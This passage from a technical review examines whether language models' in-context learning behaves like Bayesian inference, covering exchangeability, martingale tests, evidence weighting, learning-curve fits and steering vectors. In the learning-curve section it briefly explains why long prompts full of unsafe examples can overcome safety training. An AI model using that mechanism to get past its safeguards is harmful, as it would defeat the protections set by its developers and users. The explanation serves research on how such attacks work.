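The theorem can apply to a language model because multiplying the model's successive predictions gives a probability for every sequence. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls a transformer "in-context exchangeable" when these probabilities do not depend on the order of the observations, and points out that the theorem applies only in that case. An observation here is a whole unit, such as a demonstration, and the order of the tokens within it can still matter.

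Exchangeability at one fixed length does not guarantee that a sequence is a mixture of independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose someone draws both cards from a deck of one red and one black card. Red then black is as likely as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. But a mixture of independent draws from the same distribution would sometimes give two cards of the same colour, which is impossible with this deck.

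### The martingale property

A predictor has the martingale property if its forecast for the next observation equals its forecast for any later one, given the same context:

p(yₙ₊₁ = y | y₁, …, yₙ) = p(yₙ₊ₖ = y | y₁, …, yₙ) for every k

To forecast a later observation, the predictor has to average over everything it might generate in between. Suppose a predictor with a uniform prior has seen 3 heads in 4 tosses, so its forecast for heads is 4/6, or 2/3. It then imagines one more toss. With probability 2/3 this is a head and the forecast rises to 5/7. With probability 1/3 it is a tail and the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

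2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

The imagined toss contains no new information, so on average it leaves the forecast unchanged.

Every exchangeable predictor has this property, but not every predictor with the property is exchangeable. A predictor can also ignore the order of its context without being exchangeable. Two other rules for predicting coin tosses illustrate these points. The majority rule, the crude rule from the two-coin example, gives heads a probability of 0.8 if heads lead, 0.2 if tails lead and, here, 0.5 if they are tied. The running average starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

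| Predictor | Same forecast for any order of the context | Martingale property | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority rule | yes | no | no |
| Running average | no | yes | no |

After one head, the majority rule gives heads a probability of 0.8. If another toss is sampled from that forecast, the rule's average next forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, so it fails the martingale test, which requires the average to stay at 0.8. The rule also gives head-head-tail a probability of 0.08 but head-tail-head only 0.05, even though its forecasts depend only on the counts. The running average passes the martingale test, but its forecasts depend on the order of the tosses: 0.48 after a head then a tail, and 0.52 after a tail then a head. Failing the test therefore rules out Bayesian inference with independent data, but passing it is not enough to establish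 such inference.

### Pretraining as choosing a prior

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, use de Finetti's theorem to reinterpret pretraining. Training raises the probability the model gives whole sequences. If the model is exchangeable, that probability is an average over an implied prior, so training fits the prior to the data, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. Generating a long continuation then amounts to drawing a latent task from the posterior. Aswadi and colleagues use the same principle to recover a network's prior.

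This account depends entirely on exchangeability, which ordinary pretraining does not guarantee. It does not require a particular architecture or, unlike Xie and colleagues' account, a hidden Markov model. Ye and Namkoong call their main observation tautological. They acknowledge that real models can be exchangeable only over finite lengths, and that their theory does not account for the resulting error.

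In one study, researchers tried several ways of making small transformers more exchangeable on linear regression tasks, including shuffling the training data, penalising differences between one-step and two-step predictions, and changing the attention pattern so that the order of the demonstrations could not affect the prediction. Changing the attention pattern worked best. After training on sequences of eight demonstrations, the network with this change predicted longer sequences much better than a GPT-2 network with about 40 times as many parameters.

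Mittal, Li and colleagues, including Namkoong, later corrected part of this work in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025). They proved that such attention patterns do not guarantee exchangeability or the martingale property. A network, like the majority rule, can ignore the order of its context and still change its forecast, on average, as it generates data. In their synthetic tests, networks with these patterns did worse than ones with ordinary attention.

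### Tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property in six language models. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the rest. If the model lacks the property, the generated patients can shift the expected result even though they contain no new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

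They used three kinds of data:

- **Coin tosses**, with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Gaussian numbers**, with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1.
- **Patient records** in words, listing whether each patient had a fever and a fictional disease. The disease affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without.

The researchers stated in the prompt that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. For the coins and Gaussian numbers, the prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations, and the model generated continuations half as long or twice as long. They sampled 200 continuations per condition, shuffling the observations each time, and measured three things.

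The first statistic is the average of the generated values in the first half of the continuation minus their average in the second half. If heads made up 60% of the first half and 66% of the second, it would be −0.06. For Gaussian numbers, the researchers also applied it to the squared values, which can reveal a change in spread. The second statistic checks whether a value is more closely related to the next one than to one further on:

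T₂ = average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ

For coin tosses, one of the two statistics compares how often a head comes right after another head with how often a head comes k tosses after one. The martingale property requires both statistics to be zero apart from sampling error, so Falck and colleagues compared them with 95% intervals from a Bayesian predictor that generated data in the same way.

The third statistic measures uncertainty as the width of the middle half of the parameter estimates. Each continuation gives one estimate, such as the share of heads in that continuation. If the continuation length grows in proportion to n, the number of observations in the prompt, this width should shrink roughly as 1/√n for an ordinary Bayesian predictor.

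When given 50 coin tosses and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the intervals, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common with continuations of 100 tosses. The smallest model, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, did poorly even on short continuations. In a further test, the open models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were given 100 tosses and generated 1,000 more, in which heads became increasingly common.

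The results for Gaussian numbers were worse. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and continuations of only 50, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the martingale checks. GPT-3.5 passed, but its numbers had a variance of 0.711 (95% interval 0.680 to 0.742). A Bayesian predictor given a variance of 1 must generate numbers with a variance above 1, because it is also uncertain about the mean, so GPT-3.5 did not match any Bayesian predictor for the stated problem. With a mean of 0, models often passed on short continuations.

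On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian predictor. In the uncertainty test, which used a fair coin, the spread shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model, which had also done best on the coin checks, came closer to the expected rate.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were the only models with instruction tuning, and Falck and colleagues suspect that this training contributed to their poor results. Fine-tuning the small GPT-3 model on similar coin sequences and patient records helped, but the model still failed some checks.

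### How much the failures count

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. They also raise an important objection to tests with long continuations. If a model has a probability p of leaving the task at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in m steps is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the task at each toss, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 tosses, 63% over 100 and almost 100% over 1,000. Once it has left the task, its stray output becomes part of the context. The drift over 1,000 tosses is therefore weak evidence about how a model uses real demonstrations. The researchers removed outlying continuations and gave more weight to short ones for this reason.

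The objection is weaker for the Gaussian failures, which occurred in continuations half as long as the observed data. Each number takes several tokens, so the model had more chances to go wrong than with 50 coin tosses. But occasional errors do not easily explain why GPT-3.5's numbers had too little spread overall.

Another objection is that a Bayesian predictor need not treat the observations as independent. Xie and colleagues' ideal predictor for documents uses a hidden Markov model as its likelihood and is sensitive to order. A language model's prior could similarly give some probability to sequences that drift, alternate or stop being random, since ordinary text contains all of these. That prior would be a poor choice after a prompt that says the tosses are independent, but predicting from it would still be Bayesian inference. The tests therefore count against Bayesian inference with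 independent data, the only kind that de Finetti's theorem covers.

A different prior over the coin's bias can't easily explain the models' departure from Bayesian predictions, because most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same posterior after 50 or more observations. In one coin condition, replacing the uniform prior with one strongly weighted against heads moved the intervals by only about 0.0001.

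Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a different pattern when they tested newer models on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context, its average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed much of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to match its early forecasts to its later ones reduced the drift further.

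Stable forecasts were not always accurate. Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when asked directly. When Kim and colleagues instead averaged its repeated answers, accuracy was 78% with the five starting answers but only 50% without them. A stable average is also a weak test, since a model that always gave the same probabilities, whatever the question, would pass.

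Conversely, a model can violate the martingale property and still give useful estimates of uncertainty. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) studied TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian predictions. By design, TabPFN's predictions don't depend on the order of the rows, but it still appears to depart slightly from the martingale property. Even so, intervals for unknown quantities built from its generated data contained the true value about as often as they should. The size of a violation and the purpose of the forecasts therefore matter, as well as whether a violation exists.

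### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, but propose measuring what this costs in log loss. If the data come from the Bayesian predictor's own distribution, the log-loss identity from the theory of pretraining adds up over n observations to

expected extra loss = Σ E[KL(bₜ ‖ qₜ)]

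where bₜ is the Bayesian forecast for observation t and qₜ is the model's. A violation of exchangeability therefore matters for this score only if it moves the forecasts away from the Bayesian ones.

Some of the loss arises because the model has to read the observations in a particular order. Let q_g be its forecast after order g, and let q̄ be the average of its forecasts over all orders. Chlon and colleagues prove that

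average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J is the order-averaging gain. It is the expected loss that the model would avoid by averaging its forecasts over the orders instead of using one order at random. It is never negative, and it is zero when all orders give the same forecast.

In the example with 3 heads in 4 tosses, the Bayesian forecast is 2/3. Suppose a model forecasts 0.8 for half of the possible orders and 0.5 for the other half. Its KL divergences from the Bayesian forecast are 0.070 and 0.082 bits, which average 0.076. The model's average forecast, 0.65, is nearly Bayesian, with a divergence of only 0.001 bits, so order sensitivity accounts for the remaining 0.075 bits.

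Chlon and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 observations, the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger one. With four possible symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. Before calculating these figures, the researchers mixed each forecast with 1% of a uniform distribution, which limits the penalty for ruling out an outcome that occurs.

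These losses are small, but an ideal predictor would have little left to learn after 256 tosses. The smaller model's extra loss is roughly that of an ideal predictor that had seen only about 32 of the tosses, and the larger model's is roughly that of one that had seen about 52. With a divergence of 0.020 bits, order could also still matter considerably. Another of the paper's bounds allows the forecasts for two random orders to typically differ by up to 0.17.

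To check whether a simpler rule fits as well, Chlon and colleagues included a maximum-likelihood predictor, whose forecast is the share of ones so far. The table gives the KL divergence, in bits, of each model's order-averaged forecast from the two alternatives, after the same 1% adjustment.

| Observations | 7B, from Bayesian | 7B, from maximum likelihood | 14B, from Bayesian | 14B, from maximum likelihood |
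|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.019 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At 256 observations, the Bayesian and maximum-likelihood forecasts are practically the same, so the 0.020 and 0.011 bits cannot show which one the language models follow, as Chlon and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for the Bayesian forecast comes from short sequences. After four ones, for example, maximum likelihood rules out a zero, while the language models still give it some probability.

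Maximum likelihood is a weak baseline for the same reason. The results show that the models do something like adding imaginary counts, but not whether they do so through a posterior or by counting symbols in the prompt. Maximum likelihood also passes the martingale test. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, it forecasts heads with probability 3/4. If the next toss is drawn from that forecast, the average updated forecast is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4. The martingale test and the log-loss comparison can therefore detect different departures from a sensible Bayesian predictor.

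The models' predictions matched the Bayesian forecast less closely in linear regression, where they had to predict a digit from one or two inputs. After 100 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were still 0.13 bits from the forecast with one input and 0.32 bits with two. Both gaps had shrunk steadily with more demonstrations.

Chlon and colleagues looked for the source of the order sensitivity by changing the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B receives with its tokens. Restarting the numbering for each demonstration made the model's forecasts vary about 21 times less between orders, though they became slightly less accurate. Small transformers trained without any position information gave the same forecast for every order. The researchers conclude that failures of exchangeability come from the position encoding rather than the architecture. This holds for sensitivity to context order, but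 Mittal and colleagues showed that removing that sensitivity does not guarantee exchangeability.

The effect of order varied widely across practical tasks, so a small effect on one benchmark does not guarantee a small effect on another. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orders of the demonstrations lowered its loss by only 0.0023 nats and hardly changed its accuracy. When the prompt instead contained pieces of evidence for answering factual questions, averaging over their order improved predictions by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. Falck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reordering the demonstrations could reduce a model's performance from near the best known results to chance.

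The two sides have shown different things. Falck and colleagues show that the models they tested were not exact Bayesian predictors for independent data, and that the models' continuations are not a safe substitute for draws from a posterior. Chlon and colleagues show that, on simple sequences, a model can lack exchangeability and still forecast the next real observation almost as well as a Bayesian predictor. They scored forecasts on data given to the model, so their results do not cover a model conditioning on its own output.

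Both claims can hold for the same model. Suppose a model has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, and its forecast for heads is always 0.02 higher than that of a predictor with a uniform prior. On real tosses of a fair coin, this raises log loss by only about 0.001 bits per toss. But if the model generates 1,000 tosses and conditions on them, the excess heads feed back into later forecasts, and the uniform-prior estimate rises on average from 0.50 to about 0.55. This drift is almost one standard deviation of the posterior after 100 tosses, which is the uncertainty that the generated tosses are supposed to measure.

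## How much weight language models give to evidence

The same forecast can be based on different amounts of evidence. With a uniform prior, 1 head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give heads a probability of 0.5. One more head raises the first forecast to 0.6 but the second only to 0.51. Martingale tests check that a forecast stays the same on average when there is no new evidence, while other experiments measure how much it changes when new evidence arrives.

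### Updating on coin tosses

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, prompted open language models with phrases like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities they assigned to "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely affected models without instruction tuning, which mostly still gave heads a 60% to 80% probability. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%.

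Actual coin tosses had more influence. Three tosses brought Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts much closer to the true bias, though a gap remained even after 100 tosses. Model size made no clear difference in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

To study the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 tosses in which the probability of heads fell from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not match the models' forecasts, so they added a discount factor γ. Before each new toss, the counts of heads (α) and tails (β) shrink:

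α ← γα + [1 if heads, otherwise 0]

β ← γβ + [1 if tails, otherwise 0]

The predicted probability of heads is α ÷ (α + β). When γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. When γ is below 1, the total count α + β levels off at 1/(1 − γ), however long the sequence is.

| Model | γ, base version | Limit in tosses | γ, instruction-tuned version | Limit in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
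| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from poor priors, but the discounts seem too large for that. At γ = 0.47, the latest toss makes up 53% of the forecast, compared with about 1% for an ordinary Bayesian predictor after 100 tosses. The initial preference for heads also fades within a few tosses at that rate, so it cannot explain errors late in a sequence. A predictor that expected the coin to change would also discount old tosses, but it would not treat them as draws from one fixed coin. Once the total count levels off, the discounted rule is the running average from the previous section, whose forecasts depend on the order of the tosses.

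The researchers also found almost no correlation between the total attention a model placed on part of the sequence and the quality of its forecast. This result concerns only the amount of attention, not what the attention heads retrieve.

### One toss per turn

In a conversation, evidence usually arrives a little at a time. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by reporting 100 coin tosses, one per turn. Each request for a forecast also included the running totals of heads and tails, so the models did not need to count.

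Forecasts for coins with different biases moved apart as tosses accumulated, more clearly in larger models. But small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while large ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. For example, after 25 heads in 100 tosses, a predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.255. A model that gives 0.02 correctly favours tails but is far too confident. The prompt may have contributed to this overconfidence, because it told the models to predict the next flip and answer only "A" or "B", and the best single guess for this coin is always tails.

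The number of tosses per message also affected the models' forecasts, although it makes no difference to a Bayesian predictor. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance from the Bayesian forecast was 0.264 with one toss per message, 0.153 with ten and 0.182 with all 100 in one message. The difference between one message and many was smaller in larger models.

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models use what they infer about a latent variable. After seeing 50 film ratings by one user, the models had to classify the user as one of four types and predict the user's rating of another film. The table gives the total variation distance from the exact Bayesian answer, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum.

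| Model | User type | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The larger models identified the user type better, but their forecasts were further from the right one. If they had computed a posterior predictive from their posterior over types, identification and forecasts would normally improve together. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Bayesian predictor knew how each type rated every film, whereas the prompt gave only average ratings and left out the new film. Missing information alone doesn't explain why the larger models did worse, but they may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did with coins.

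### Measuring the weight of a belief

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, which is the forecast it gives now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. They give a model old evidence in which a share π of the tosses are heads, followed by m new tosses in which the share is κ. After repeating this with different shares, they fit the line

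forecast = c + aπ + Sκ

The slope a measures how much the old evidence still affects the forecast, and S measures the effect of the new evidence. The weight is

w = m × a ÷ S

Suppose there are 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. With a uniform prior, the forecast is (1 + 64π + 16κ) ÷ 82, so a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20. The weight is 16 × a/S = 16 × 64/16 = 64, which is the number of old tosses.

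Since w is a ratio, it doesn't change if a model pulls all its forecasts towards 0.5 and so halves both slopes. It also depends little on the prior. For a fixed coin, a Bayesian forecast depends only on the total numbers of heads and tails, so an old head counts as much as a new one. (The fitted slopes would be less reliable with something like the two-coin prior, under which the forecast jumps instead of rising steadily.)

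### Sixty-four tosses in two forms

Li and colleagues applied this measure to nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They told the models that a coin had an unknown but fixed probability of heads. The old evidence was either an ordered list of the tosses or just the counts of heads and tails. Both forms should have the same weight, since the order is irrelevant. The models then estimated either the number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next one. The table gives the weight of 64 old tosses, measured with 16 new ones.

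| Model | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
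| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151. Larger models came no closer to 64. The three largest gave the record and the summary similar weights when asked about the next toss, but neither weight was more than half of what it should have been. (Gemma-3-27B gave too little probability to valid numbers on the first question. The figure of 25 for Llama is also unreliable, because its estimate barely depended on the record at all.)

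Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't use the fitted line. They selected records and summaries that led to nearly the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to each. An ideal predictor's final estimate should be 0.098 higher if 75% of the new tosses are heads than if 25% are. In Qwen3-32B, the difference was 0.096 after a record and 0.101 after a summary. In Gemma-3-27B it was 0.153 and 0.238, and in Qwen3.8-27B it was 0.110 and 0.044. Of the six smaller models, only Qwen3-32B responded about equally to the new tosses in both cases, but it still gave the summary five times as much weight as the record when asked about the next 100 tosses.

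Layout alone could change how much weight the models gave to new tosses. When the new tosses appeared on a new line after 64 old ones, the slope S for the next-token forecast was 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.20 for an ideal predictor. When the new tosses continued the line of old ones, the slopes were 0.00 and 0.18, respectively.

Gupta and colleagues' discount factor doesn't hold across formats either. With γ = 0.47, the value for instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses should have almost no weight after 16 new tosses. In the format used by Li and colleagues, the record had a weight of 17 in the same model's next-token forecasts.

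The weight a model gives to evidence can also depend on how it expresses its forecast. Llama-3.1-8B's next-token forecast followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but its estimate for the next 100 tosses followed the record with a slope of only 0.02. When a source reported the probability instead, the slope was 0.01 for the next-token forecast and 0.99 for the estimate. This helps explain why stating the coin's bias had so little effect in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, who measured only next-token forecasts.

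### Re-reading instead of storing

A posterior contains both a forecast and the strength of the evidence for it. A model that stored one should therefore respond to new tosses in the same way whether the earlier tosses were listed or summarized, and whichever question came next. Li and colleagues propose that models estimate the amount of evidence from the prompt each time rather than storing it, and that the weight they give the evidence depends on what they recover from the text.

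They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by letting the model process all 64 tosses normally, then preventing later positions from attending to the first 48. This reduced the record's influence on the forecast to 34% of its original strength and its weight from 14.4 tosses to 4.2. Blocking attention should have made little difference if the last 16 positions had already stored a posterior for the whole record.

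They also tried to transfer the weight directly by copying hidden states from the last four positions of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record in Qwen3.8-27B. The model still gave the short record the weight of about 2 tosses, compared with 21 for the long one. Adding the average difference between the hidden states of long and short records did not transfer the weight either. These results make it unlikely that the end of the record contains a summary the model can simply use later, though a posterior could still be stored in some other form.

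Writing out the counts largely solved the problem. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, in either form. They usually stated the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. They sometimes miscounted a record, and then they generally based the answer on the wrong count. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 179 of the 183 cases where the correct count would have given a different answer.

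A model can re-read the prompt and still make Bayesian predictions. The counting procedure from the first section, for example, works directly from the prompt and gives old evidence exactly the right weight. However, the models' direct answers seem to recover the proportion of heads better than the number of tosses. The results are therefore evidence for prompt lookup over a stored posterior, and against the claim that these answers are Bayesian in this task.

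These findings are compatible with the close match on simple sequences that Chlon and colleagues reported. If a coin's bias stays the same, old and new tosses usually contain similar shares of heads, so giving them the wrong relative weight often changes the forecast only slightly. The error matters much more when the new evidence disagrees with the old. Li and colleagues also studied only the estimation of a coin's bias, which requires weighting the evidence precisely. To recognise a translation task, a model needs only enough evidence to prefer translation over the alternatives. Yan and colleagues found that the hidden states of small networks tracked exact posteriors, but those networks had trained on a few fixed tasks, so they could represent a posterior without keeping a count.

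Some of the newest proprietary models did much better than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64 with reasoning switched off, and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave them 66. GPT-6 Sol, also without reasoning, gave records a weight of 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. The open models' failure to improve with size is therefore not a general limit on language models. We can't tell from the proprietary models' replies whether the models stored the amount of evidence or recalculated it. Their prompts also differed slightly from those used for the table.

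### Fitting a Bayesian learning curve

Curves of performance against the number of demonstrations provide a more indirect test. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the curve an ideal predictor should follow. Let ρₘ be the prior of task m and Pₘ the probability that this task gives to each demonstration. After n demonstrations, the task's posterior is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ. Averaging the tasks' forecasts with these weights gives the expected probability of the next correct example:

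p = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) ÷ Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

The extra parameter K allows one demonstration to count as more or less than one Bayesian update.

Suppose the true task has a prior of 0.01 and gives each correct example a probability of 0.8, while a competing task has a prior of 0.99 and gives each correct example a probability of 0.2. With K = 1, each demonstration multiplies the odds for the true task by 4. The predicted probability of a correct example is 0.21 with no demonstrations, 0.44 after three, 0.75 after five and 0.80 after ten. With K = 0.5, reaching the same probabilities takes twice as many demonstrations.

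Arora and colleagues compared this formula with three curves that do not assume Bayesian inference. They tested all four on seven language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues. The table gives the error relative to the average probability.

| Curve | GINC, fitted to all the data | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Language models |
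|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |

On GINC, the Bayesian formula was clearly best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first few points. Its fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five tasks, as they should be, since the tasks were equally common in training. Both results are better evidence for the formula than a good fit alone. For the language models, however, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

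The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower fitted priors for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but enough demonstrations still brought the posterior close to its maximum. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks and leaves knowledge of the tasks intact. That would explain why long prompts full of unsafe examples can overcome safety training. However, this explanation depends on interpreting one fitted parameter as a prior, and formulas without priors fit the language models about as well.

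### Prompts and steering as changes to one belief

The learning curve for flipped labels from Bigelow and colleagues has a second part, which covers steering. They created a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of prompt from the average for another, then added a multiple of it while the model processed the prompt. Their full formula for the log odds of one concept over its alternative is

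b + kμ + γN^(1−α)

where μ is the strength of the steering and k is the effect of each unit. As before, b is the log prior odds, and the last term is the discounted evidence from N demonstrations. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the demonstrations are, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change to the prior.

The formula predicts how many demonstrations it takes for the new behaviour to become more likely than the old one:

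N* = [−(b + kμ) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −8, k = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model changes to the new behaviour at 64 demonstrations. Steering one unit towards that behaviour lowers the number to 36, and steering one unit away raises it to 100.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer as one of five personas would. Each persona's correct answers were half "yes" and half "no", so steering could not succeed just by making "yes" more likely. Across the five personas, the formula's held-out predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The correlation for the predicted crossing points was 0.97.

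These fits show that the effects of demonstrations and steering add up predictably in log odds over the range tested, but they are weaker evidence for a prior inside the model. The softmax turns any steady change in the scores into an S-shaped curve of probabilities, so steering could produce the curve without changing a prior. The formula also covers only two alternatives at a time. It stopped fitting the results when steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

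### When new evidence undoes steering

Li and colleagues tested whether a steered forecast responds to later evidence as a natural one would. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of records with 75% and 25% heads. They added this vector once, at the last few positions of a 16-toss record. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the next-token forecast by about as much as the difference between the real records.

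After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the steered difference remained, compared with 42% of the difference between natural records. An ideal predictor with a uniform prior would have kept 53%. In Qwen3-8B, 7% to 24% of the steered difference remained, compared with 43% for natural records. A passage about a library, as long as the new tosses, did not remove the effect in either model, so the new evidence caused the drop rather than the extra text. This fits the re-reading account, because the prompt contained no tosses to support the steered answer.

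Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, keeping 34% to 61% of the steered difference, compared with 29% after natural records. Three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to all earlier positions, which may have preserved the added vector. However, it was the only such model in the steering tests, and it also differed from the others in size and generation.

The findings of Li and colleagues are consistent with the good fits of Bigelow and colleagues, who kept steering active while the model read the demonstrations. When Li and colleagues also applied their vector at every position, new tosses did not remove its effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector added a roughly constant amount to the log odds of heads.

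Adding a constant to the log odds correctly represents a change in the prior odds between two personas, because evidence can accumulate until it outweighs the constant, but it misrepresents a prior about a coin's bias. Suppose a predictor with a uniform prior has seen 12 heads in 16 tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.72. After 1,000 more tosses, half of them heads, its forecast should fall to 0.50. If a constant added to the log odds had instead raised the forecast from 0.50 to 0.72, the forecast would still be about 0.72 after those tosses.
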